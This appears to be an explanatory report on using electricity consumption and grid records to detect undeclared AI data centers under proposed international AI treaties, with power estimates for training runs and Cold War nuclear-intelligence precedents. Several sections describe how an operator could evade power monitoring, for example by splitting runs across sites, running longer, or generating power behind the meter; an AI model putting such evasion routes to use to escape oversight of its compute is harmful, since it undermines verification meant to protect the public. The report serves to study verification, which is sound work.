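# Electricity Consumption and Grid Data as Indicators of Hidden AI Compute

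## What is a hidden AI data center, and why look for it in electricity records?

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers and keeps them powered, cooled and connected. An AI data center holds large numbers of specialized chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, which developers use to build AI models (training) and run finished ones (inference). It is hidden, or undeclared, when its owner conceals its existence, size or use for AI from someone entitled to know. The idea comes mostly from proposals for international agreements on AI, under which states would accept limits and check that others complied. The verifier is the state or international body that does the checking, and the operator is whoever runs the data center.

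A verifier could check electricity use, among other things. The largest AI sites draw about as much power as a town or a city, usually from a grid whose owners have to plan for the demand, meter it and bill for it.

### What an agreement might limit

Draft agreements mostly limit either training runs or clusters. A limit on training caps the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A limit on clusters caps the number of chips anyone may connect without supervision, or the chips' combined speed in FLOP per second.

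The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some well-known models of 2025 had already used. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

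Other drafts set much looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits from four drafts: the treaty above, a "pause button" proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Miotti and Aguirre give their cluster limits in FLOP per second. The table converts these to H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the rate used for the timings in the draft treaty.

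| Proposal | Training: oversight from | Training: ban above | Clusters: oversight above | Clusters: ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100e | none given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100 H100e | about 10,000 H100e |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,000 H100e | about 100,000 H100e |

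The spread in the cluster columns matters a great deal for electricity records, because sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at the chips, which no grid record will single out, while a hundred thousand need their own substation. The limits on cluster size and total compute are also only loosely linked, because a smaller cluster can reach the same total by running longer. By the treaty's timings, 10,000 H100e reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, 1,000 in just under 12 days, and 100 in about four months.

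Inspectors at declared sites can enforce only part of an international AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into confirming that declared uses of computing follow the rules and confirming that no undeclared uses exist. Even a thorough inspection can't account for chips at other sites, where many chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten, using counts by the research group Epoch AI, report that public catalogs of large AI facilities cover 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Chips missing from a public catalog are not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and no treaty obliged anyone to report.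 Still, the million or so unaccounted for give a rough ceiling on what a secret cluster could contain today.

### Three cases of hiding

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs, which may take place in a known data center. When using electricity data, it helps to draw a further distinction, because a power measurement that works in one case can be useless in another.

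An unknown site is one that the verifier does not know to be a data center. It may be a new building in a remote place or a hall inside an existing factory. Its load (the power a customer draws at a given moment) might reveal it if the verifier expected no load there, or if the load is larger than the supposed business would need. To find it, the verifier has to search a whole country.

An understated site is one whose operator admits to the data center but declares fewer chips than it holds. The verifier already knows where the site is, so the task is to measure its power use accurately and check whether the declared chips could use that much.

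Undeclared work is the hardest case to detect from electricity use. The site and all its chips are declared, but the operator uses them for forbidden training instead of, for example, permitted inference. The total power draw may hardly change, so any sign would have to be in how the power varies over time, or in measurements taken much closer to the chips than a utility's meter.

### Power, energy and the route to the meter

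Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in kilowatts, megawatts (MW) or gigawatts. Energy is the total used over a period. A constant load of 1 MW uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, or 8.76 gigawatt-hours (GWh), in a year of 8,760 hours. Engineers size lines and transformers for power, while annual statistics report energy, so a verifier often has to convert one into the other. This requires the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. A site with a 100 MW peak uses about 788 GWh a year at a load factor of 0.9 and 438 GWh at 0.5. Without the load factor, a verifier can't tell from a yearly total whether a customer used a steady 50 MW or 100 MW half the time.

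The two kinds of treaty limit line up with these two quantities. If a site performs η operations for each joule of electricity, then:

- a training run of C operations uses C/η joules of energy;
- a cluster working at R operations per second draws R/η watts of power.

So an operator can do the same training run with a tenth of the chips in ten times as long, using about the same energy but a tenth of the power. η also keeps rising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites growth in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same computation needs roughly a tenth of the electricity after five years.

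A data center's power figure also depends on where it is measured. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and facility power adds cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network switches. Cooling and ventilation historically used 25–40% of all the electricity at air-cooled sites on land. With no other overhead, a site with 150 MW of equipment would draw 200 to 250 MW at the meter. A modern site should have less overhead, but the same cluster can be accurately described as 70, 150 or 200 MW, depending on what is included.

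Electricity reaches a data center by a route with several stages, and different people make records at each.

| Point on the route | What happens there | Records that arise |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Generators turn fuel, water, wind or sunlight into electricity | Output reports, fuel purchases, operating permits |
| Transmission line | High-voltage lines carry it across country | The grid operator's flow data and planning studies, route permits |
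| Substation | Transformers lower the voltage for the customer | The customer's connection request, equipment orders, construction permits |
| Meter | The utility measures what passes to the customer | Readings, bills, the supply contract |
| Inside the site | Power divides among chips, cooling and other equipment | The operator's own sensor data, company energy reports |

Some records span several stages. National statistics add up thousands of plants and customers. A power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a plant's output, can link a plant to a buyer even when no electricity passes directly between them. A data center with its own power plant bypasses the grid that normally connects plants to customers. Engineers call this supply behind-the-meter generation because the utility's meter does not record it.

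Official statistics tend to cover electricity supply better than electricity use. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, runs ten electric power surveys. According to EIA (2025), these collect data from the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency acknowledged in November 2026 that no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centers. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also criticizes the lack of comprehensive facility-level data.

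The EIA has begun to fill the gap. In March 2026 it announced voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers (EIA 2026). In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the EIA wrote that it planned to follow these with a mandatory survey. The proposal that Voltgrid News describes would cover every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, about 1,400 respondents, once a year from 2027, though the notice does not specify whether they would have to answer. The agency would publish only aggregate data. Such a survey reaches operators the agency already knows about, so it would not find a hidden site directly. But a verifier with access to the individual returns could use them to account for known loads, which would make an unexplained load easier to spot.

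### The argument and its weak step

The case for looking in electricity records runs as follows.

1. Computation takes electricity, and computation on the scale that most of the drafts would ban takes a lot of it.
2. Supplying that electricity takes equipment and fuel: generators, lines, transformers, and machinery to carry the heat away.
3. Equipment and fuel leave records, because other people have to build, sell, license and pay for them. Some of the equipment is also visible from above. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed aluminum smelters and desalination plants, whose power needs are comparable to those of large data centers.
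4. A verifier who obtains these records can set them against the declared data centers and the other known users, and send inspectors to whatever remains unexplained.

The fourth step is the weak one, because a record of power use does not show what the power was for. Koopmanschap and Barten considered a site with 10,000 H100e, which they estimate would draw 10 MW around the clock. A steady draw of that size is unusual among ordinary commercial buildings and will be obvious to the utility. But several hundred to more than a thousand data centers worldwide would look the same, as would many of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the EIA has identified in the United States, and smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and big hospital campuses. They conclude that the size of a load cannot by itself identify an AI site. At 1 MW, the load could also come from a hotel, a supermarket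 or a cold-storage warehouse.

The difficulty is the base rate, meaning the share of sites showing a given sign that are hidden data centers. Suppose a verifier flags 1,000 steady 10 MW loads and one of them is a secret AI cluster. This narrows the search from a whole country to 1,000 addresses, but any one address is still almost certainly not the cluster. Ordinary growth in data centers lengthens the list and makes each large new load less unusual. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, quoted by ARI, projects that data centers will rise from 4.4% of US electricity demand to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

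Finding no sign of a data center in the records proves little either, since a site may generate its own power. This approach also requires the verifier to obtain the records, through espionage or a treaty right.

### Where verification proposals place power monitoring

Published proposals nearly always treat electricity as one source of leads among several. Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods and put energy monitoring among the five that count as national technical means, which a state can use without the other side's consent. A state could spy on grid data or measure grid activity with its own devices, then estimate how much computation a site does from the energy it receives. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that placing a data center inside a power plant could evade the method.

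Scher and Thiergart describe two uses of electricity data. The first, which they call power grid analysis, is to search for unknown sites. The second, power accounting, is to check known sites for understated computing capacity. Inspectors compare a site's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use. They note that this works poorly where old and new chips, or AI and non-AI machines, share a building.

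They are doubtful about the search. In an appendix arguing that verifiers should track chips from the factory onward, they consider a state that splits a training run of 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Each site of 5,000 chips would need about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, which they judge too little to be a useful sign. They think detection might work if only clusters above 50,000 chips mattered.

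A year later, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gave power monitoring a better assessment, rating it "very useful" for international verification at 10,000 H100e and above. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because the treaty gives the method no rating for clusters of 1,000 or fewer, and the 5,000-chip site falls between those sizes. For a government searching its own territory, the treaty rates power monitoring only "somewhat useful", even at the largest sizes. It does not explain the difference, but a government has more options at home than a foreign verifier does, since it can require owners to report and can inspect them.

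Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found power monitoring, as a means of detecting hidden capacity, in five:

- the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues;
- *A Narrow Path*;
- the Wasil paper;
- a 2025 report on verification by Ben Harack and colleagues;
- the Scher and Thiergart report.

Six of the proposals include satellite surveillance. The proposals by Al Ramiah and by Aguirre omit electricity monitoring along with every other method in the comparison for finding hidden sites. The only other proposal that doesn't use electricity data to find hidden sites is by Baker and colleagues. It does use power meters, but inside known data centers, where the readings help show whether an operator has accounted for all the computing that took place.

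Koopmanschap and Barten value electricity data mainly as a complement to overhead imagery. A building that looks ordinary in satellite images may draw far too much power for its supposed business, while images of a site with unremarkable power records may show cooling towers out of proportion to its size. They treat the two signs as independent, so a verifier can rule out more candidate sites with both than with either alone.

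## How much electricity would a hidden AI project use?

Electricity records can only expose a hidden project if its load is large enough to stand out in them. A verifier can estimate that load from the size of the computation, in two steps:

- chips needed = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × utilization × duration in seconds)
- power = chips needed × power per chip

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. In training it is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

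### Two worked cases

Recent frontier training runs used roughly 10²⁶ operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Suppose a run of that size lasts 90 days (7.8 million seconds) on H100s that can each do 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilization and 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Each chip then completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the run needs about 32,500 chips, which draw 42 MW and use 91 GWh in total.

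The number of chips, their power draw and their energy use all scale with the number of operations, so a run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, needs only 325 chips over the same 90 days. They draw 0.42 MW and use a little under 1 GWh. A utility would have to plan for the load of the larger run, but this one draws less power than many supermarkets or hotels.

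Known training runs give similar figures. Epoch AI lists 22 MW for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ operations) and 110 MW for xAI's Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶ operations). Scaling these to 10²⁶ operations, without adjusting for run length, gives 58 MW and 31 MW. The same scaling gives 90 MW for OpenAI's GPT-4, which dates from 2023 and probably ran on an older generation of chips.

Developers spend most of their research computing on experiments and on models they never release. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run made up less than a quarter of the total at each of three companies studied. If a secret project followed the same pattern, its 32,500 chips would be busy for at least a year instead of 90 days. They would still draw 42 MW, but they would use at least four times as much energy. A project that copied a published method might need far fewer experiments.

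### How much each input could change the answer

The figure of 1.3 kW per chip covers only the servers, so the utility's meter would record more. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip ratings by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, which gives 1.27 kW. Cooling and power conversion add to this. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI used an average PUE of 1.14 for specialized AI sites in 2023, which brings the total to about 1.5 kW per H100.

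Epoch AI's newer *Methodology* gives a higher figure. It adds 14% for switches and other equipment between the servers, then multiplies by a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies or 1.4 for everyone else. These PUEs are for peak load and tend to be higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. By this method, an H100 accounts for 1.7 to 2.0 kW. With a range of 1.5 to 2.0 kW per H100, the 10²⁶ run would need about 50 to 65 MW at the meter.

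The worked cases use the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, but the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses. At the same utilization, an 8-bit run would need half the chips and half the power. The treaty's timings assume 10¹⁵ operations per second from each H100, which is consistent with 8-bit training at about 50% utilization. Scher and colleagues also assume 8-bit training at that utilization in their cost estimates. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 130 H100s for 90 days.

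Utilization matters less. The run needs a third more chips at 30% utilization than at 40%, and a fifth fewer at 50%. But errors in the assumed number format, utilization and power per chip multiply. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 19 MW with 8-bit numbers, 50% utilization and 1.5 kW per chip, and nearly 90 MW with 16-bit numbers, 30% utilization and 2.0 kW per chip.

The operator chooses how long a training run lasts, so a verifier can't treat the duration as fixed. Spread over a full year, the 10²⁶ run needs about 8,000 H100s and 12 to 16 MW at the meter. Epoch AI notes that many runs already exceed 100 days, but it expects durations to grow more slowly from now on because commercial developers want to try new ideas quickly. A secret project under a worldwide ban would have fewer competitors, so it might well accept a slower run.

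The operator can also split the chips among several sites, such as the 5,000-chip ones that Scher and Thiergart consider. The 90-day run would need seven such sites, each drawing 7 to 10 MW. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind has already trained models across multiple data center campuses. Splitting the run makes each load smaller but doesn't reduce the total energy.

These figures all assume chips running at their full power rating. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A verifier who assumed full power when calculating a cluster's size from its yearly energy use would underestimate it by 20–40%.

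### The proposed limits in megawatts

The next table converts the limits in the four draft agreements into electricity use, assuming 1.5 to 2.0 kW per H100. For the training limits, it also assumes a 90-day run, 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, as in the worked cases. It includes one limit from Koopmanschap and Barten's collection that applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model.

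| Limit | Where it appears | H100s | Power at the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 10²² FLOP | Oversight: Scher and colleagues | 3 | 5–7 kW |
| Post-training, 10²³ FLOP | Ban: Scher and colleagues | 33 | 50–65 kW |
| Training, 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban: Scher and colleagues | 325 | 0.5–0.65 MW |
| Training, 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban: Al Ramiah; oversight: Miotti, Aguirre | 3,250 | 5–6.5 MW |
| Training, 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban: Miotti, Aguirre | 325,000 | 490–650 MW |
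| Cluster, 16 H100e | Oversight: Scher and colleagues | 16 | 24–32 kW |
| Cluster, about 100 H100e | Oversight: Miotti | 100 | 0.15–0.2 MW |
| Cluster, about 1,000 H100e | Oversight: Aguirre | 1,000 | 1.5–2 MW |
| Cluster, about 10,000 H100e | Ban: Miotti | 10,000 | 15–20 MW |
| Cluster, about 100,000 H100e | Ban: Aguirre | 100,000 | 150–200 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become much harder to detect below 10 MW. Only the bans in Miotti's and Aguirre's drafts correspond to loads above that size. Koopmanschap and Barten's own conversion gives fewer megawatts than the table, apparently because they leave out cooling.

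Sixteen H100s, the treaty's limit, draw about 21 kW at the servers. With cooling, they use as much electricity as 20 to 27 average American homes. A cluster that small is of little use for breaking the training limit, because it would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations at the treaty's own rate, or five years at the rate in the worked cases. A cluster of a few hundred chips is a harder problem for the treaty, because it could break the training limit in one season with a load of about half a megawatt. Electricity records are unlikely to reveal a cluster of that size, so the treaty would have to depend on its other measures, especially chip tracking.

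Known AI data centers are far larger. In late 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. At 60–80% average use, they would draw 12 to 16 GW. These sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 1.475 million H100s. At the utilization in the worked cases, Colossus 2 could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in two days.

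A separate hidden site for the 90-day run, at 50 to 65 MW, would be among the smallest on the list and easy to overlook. Epoch AI finds data centers mainly through news, company statements and satellite images, and acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity.

Most power figures for known sites are estimates, which Epoch AI often derives from the number and size of the cooling units. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

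### Less power for the same computation

The megawatt figures in the table will go out of date because new chips do more work with the same power. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, or 1.2 kW per H100e. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW per H100e.

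The contrast is greater between individual buildings, each with about 79 MW of IT power. The first opened in April 2024 with about 40,000 H100e. The third, which probably opened in June 2026, added about 111,000. Epoch AI expects the fifth to add about 401,000 in July 2028, ten times as much as the first for the same power. Google had not started construction on the fifth building by May 2026, and the projection depends on a guess about which chips Google will install.

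Across the industry, the improvement is slower. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. A broader set of chips, including less advanced ones, has improved by 26% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. Together these imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites rises by about 43% a year, close to the higher rate.

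These rates are lower than the 60% a year that Scher and Thiergart cite. At 40% a year, the electricity needed for a given computation falls to a tenth in about seven years, compared with about five at 60%. Efficiency may also improve in jumps. Epoch AI reports NVIDIA's claim that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation.

Frontier training runs nevertheless use more power every year, because developers have increased the computation faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown by 4 to 5 times a year. Longer runs and better chips offset part of that growth, so power grew by 2.2 times a year. The largest runs passed 100 MW by 2025, and Epoch AI forecasts that they will use 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

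The trend that matters to a verifier depends on the hidden project's goal. If the project is trying to keep up with an unrestricted frontier, its load will grow and become easier to detect. If an agreement has stopped the frontier from advancing, the project only has to exceed a fixed number of operations, and the load needed to do that shrinks over time.

Better algorithms further reduce the power needed by cutting the number of operations required to reach a given level of ability. Better chips use less electricity per operation, so the two gains multiply. For example, if algorithmic progress halved the operations needed each year and chips became 40% more efficient each year, the power needed to match the model from the 42 MW run would fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, to about 5 MW after two years and 2 MW after three.

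An agreement could slow both trends, though probably not equally. A hidden cluster benefits from better chips only if its operator can get them, so a working system for tracking new chips would limit the cluster to the efficiency of its original chips. Algorithms are much harder to control because they don't have to be shipped. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on them, and its limits could also change after it took effect. But lowering a limit to keep pace with better algorithms would mean searching for smaller electrical loads.

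### When the chips are less efficient

A country that can't buy the best chips needs more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia whose Huawei Ascend chips provide an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power, with 170 MW of IT power. That is 2.1 kW per H100e, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 kW at the five largest American sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a second site in the region also uses Ascend chips, and its figure is 1.8 kW per H100e.

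A cluster of 32,500 H100e would need about 68 MW of IT power at Horinger's efficiency, 27 MW at that of Colossus 2, and only 6 MW at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the fifth building in Omaha. If a verifier measured 30 MW of IT power but knew nothing about the chips, the site could therefore hold anywhere from about 14,000 to 36,000 H100e with types of equipment already in use.

Huawei's next generation of chips may not close the gap. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028, which would raise its power per H100e to 2.5 kW. The last building in that projection would use the Ascend 950. One version, the 950DT, has about half the 8-bit performance of an H100. The Ascend 950 uses smaller pieces of silicon than the previous model, probably because Huawei's Chinese manufacturer can produce them with fewer defects.

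These comparisons use theoretical peak performance. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips fall further behind NVIDIA's in actual use because their software is less mature. With lower utilization, a project needs more chips or a longer run, and either uses more energy. A secret Chinese project that relied on domestic chips would therefore be easier to find in electricity records than an American project of the same computing capacity.

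### Share of a country's electricity

The share of a country's electricity that a given load would use varies widely with the size of the country's power system. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares a constant 30 GW load with several countries' electricity generation in 2024. The load would equal about 2.5% of generation in China, 5% in the United States, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. The table scales the figures for China (the large country) and the United Kingdom (the medium one) down to smaller loads, and assumes a round 10,000 GWh a year for the small country. Generation is used here to approximate consumption, though the two differ because of imports, exports and grid losses.

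| Constant load | Energy in a year | Share in China | Share in the UK | Share in a small country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 8.76 GWh | 0.00008% | 0.003% | 0.09% |
| 10 MW | 87.6 GWh | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| 100 MW | 876 GWh | 0.008% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1 GW | 8,760 GWh | 0.08% | 3% | 88% |

For a site that averages 60–80% of its capacity, the shares are proportionally lower. The 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would use roughly 100 to 140 GWh at the meter. That is about 0.001% of a year's electricity in China, 0.04% in the United Kingdom, and a little over 1% in the small country. The 10²⁴ run would use a hundredth as much, or about 0.01% in the small country.

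## Has electricity use exposed secret activity before?

Governments and utilities used electricity data to investigate secret activity long before AI data centers existed. In the 1950s, the CIA studied the Soviet power grid to estimate how much material the Soviet Union was making for nuclear weapons. The method worked well for one type of uranium plant but missed the type that replaced it, which needed about a fiftieth of the electricity. More recently, utilities have searched for illegal cryptocurrency mines. These resemble a hidden AI cluster more closely, since they are also buildings full of computers that run day and night.

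### The Urals power grid

Uranium for weapons is usually enriched to at least 90% U-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. A plant's output was proportional to the power it consumed, so an analyst who knew its power supply could estimate its production.

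Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division tried to find out how much power reached three secret sites in the Urals: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and a site of unknown purpose near Nizhnyaya Tura. Soviet censors checked every article about the region's electricity, and the authorities severely restricted travel there.

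In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled the power flows around Boston, found a photograph of the regional grid's control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. The photograph showed a wall diagram of the power plants, substations and lines. Someone had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture. Reeves knew of nobody in the United States or Britain who could read the symbols. His reasoning went roughly as follows.

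1. One long panel in the diagram had to be the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. Reeves recognized the arrangement of its lines from a drawing in a Soviet trade journal.
2. Soviet publications stated that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the south. Following these lines across the diagram identified four more panels.
3. If certain dots stood for generators, two of the power plants had eight and five. A British delegation had seen the same numbers on a visit in 1957, so the reading was probably right.
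4. Some large substations were not needed to serve any city, which made them likely supply points for the atomic sites. A less tightly cropped copy of the photograph pointed to another one at Verkh-Neyvinsk.
5. An anniversary book on electricity in the Urals gave the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at Verkh-Neyvinsk instead. A photograph from a reconnaissance balloon later showed that the route bypassed the nearest industrial city, so the power plant at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two atomic sites.
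6. Reeves could then calculate how much power each site received from the generators and lines connected to it.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Verkh-Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and Kyshtym 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. The site near Nizhnyaya Tura apparently used up to 100 MW. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the sites, but clouds covered Kyshtym. The substations were much as Reeves had deduced, and analysts concluded from the photographs that his figure for Verkh-Neyvinsk was only about 10% too high.

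Reeves took eight months to produce these numbers, using 103 Soviet newspaper and journal references, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. CIA managers had doubted that the work would ever give reliable results. A second team was attempting the same thing by estimating the region's total generation and subtracting ordinary consumption.

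Satellite images of the lines would save a verifier today much of this effort. But Reeves's targets were enormous, an advantage that someone looking for hidden AI compute might lack. A later CIA report estimated that the Urals had about 6,500 MW of generating capacity, so Verkh-Neyvinsk alone accounted for roughly 15% of it. The 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would need 50 to 65 MW, or about 1% of that capacity. Two such runs would fit within the margin of error of the estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk.

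Reeves also knew where to look, because the CIA had already identified all three places as atomic sites. He was measuring their power supply, not searching the Soviet Union for unexplained loads. His measurements didn't show what a site was for. Only the U-2 photographs established that the one near Nizhnyaya Tura made and stored nuclear weapons.

### When the same work needs less power

Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 US intelligence had found every Soviet center for making weapons material and had reasonably accurate figures for the power reaching the diffusion plants. But the CIA's estimates of the plants' uranium output were very uncertain, because it didn't know how efficiently they used that power. A verifier who knows a data center's power supply but not its chips would be similarly unsure how much computing it does.

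US intelligence also missed that the Soviet Union was replacing diffusion with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate heavier gas molecules from lighter ones. A pilot centrifuge plant opened in 1957 at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA called Verkh-Neyvinsk, and was already operating when Reeves estimated the site's power supply. A full industrial plant was running there by 1964. In an estimate that year, US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges, partly because its diffusion plants were so large.

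The amount of electricity involved helps explain the mistake. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which depend on the quantities of uranium and how far the plant separates the isotopes. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula:

- separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)
- V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

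P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. A simple implosion bomb needs about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Making that much at 90% U-235 from natural uranium, with 0.3% left in the waste, takes about 4,800 SWU. The next table combines the 4,800 SWU with the electricity figures in World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

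| Method | Electricity per SWU | Energy for one bomb's worth | Average load over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | about 2,500 kWh | 12 GWh | 1.4 MW |
| Modern centrifuges | about 50 kWh | 0.24 GWh | 27 kW |

A centrifuge plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year could therefore use about as much electricity as 16 H100s with cooling. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster the draft treaty would allow without monitoring.

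Nobody would build a diffusion plant small enough to draw only the load in the table. Wood and colleagues explain that a single diffusion stage separates the isotopes so slightly that a plant needs a very long chain of them, whereas simple centrifuges can reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a 1960 study by Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a small secret centrifuge plant would need 4 MW, compared with hundreds or even thousands of megawatts for a diffusion plant. That is far above 27 kW, probably because the study assumed early machines and enough uranium for several weapons.

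At the rates in the table, the 1,000 MW that Reeves estimated for Verkh-Neyvinsk would provide 3.5 million SWU a year. Modern centrifuges could do the same work with 20 MW. Early Soviet machines must have been less efficient, but even at five times the consumption they would have needed only 100 MW, within the 150 MW margin of error. The site could therefore have doubled its enrichment capacity without a noticeable change in its power supply.

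### Kemp's argument and the replies

Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, summarizes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp's comparison of centrifuges with earlier enrichment plants. The wartime American plants at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, but by the 1960s a centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of enriched uranium a year could fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly any country could build simple centrifuges without foreign help or restricted materials, and that secret programs are "enormously difficult" to detect. He argues that centrifuges have undermined efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling technology, which would mean governments need to pay more attention to why countries want the weapons.

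Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts of electricity per square meter, similar to a food service business, while a diffusion plant uses about 10,000. A centrifuge plant therefore gives off too little heat to stand out in infrared images. It can also occupy an ordinary industrial building, and little gas escapes because its pipes mostly operate below atmospheric pressure.

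Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) reviews the historical record. The United States learned of the Soviet centrifuge plants only after the Soviet Union collapsed, about 34 years after the first large one opened. China began its program in 1961, and US intelligence remained unsure about it for almost two decades, despite a tip from a human source. Iraq's program came to light after the country's defeat in 1991, and Libya's went undetected for about 16 years. The United States probably discovered Iran's sooner, within about six years, but Iran had bought equipment and designs from a smuggling network that intelligence agencies were watching. Because these failures involved every method of intelligence, they don't show how well electricity records work alone, but they do suggest that other methods may also miss a plant whose load is too small to notice.

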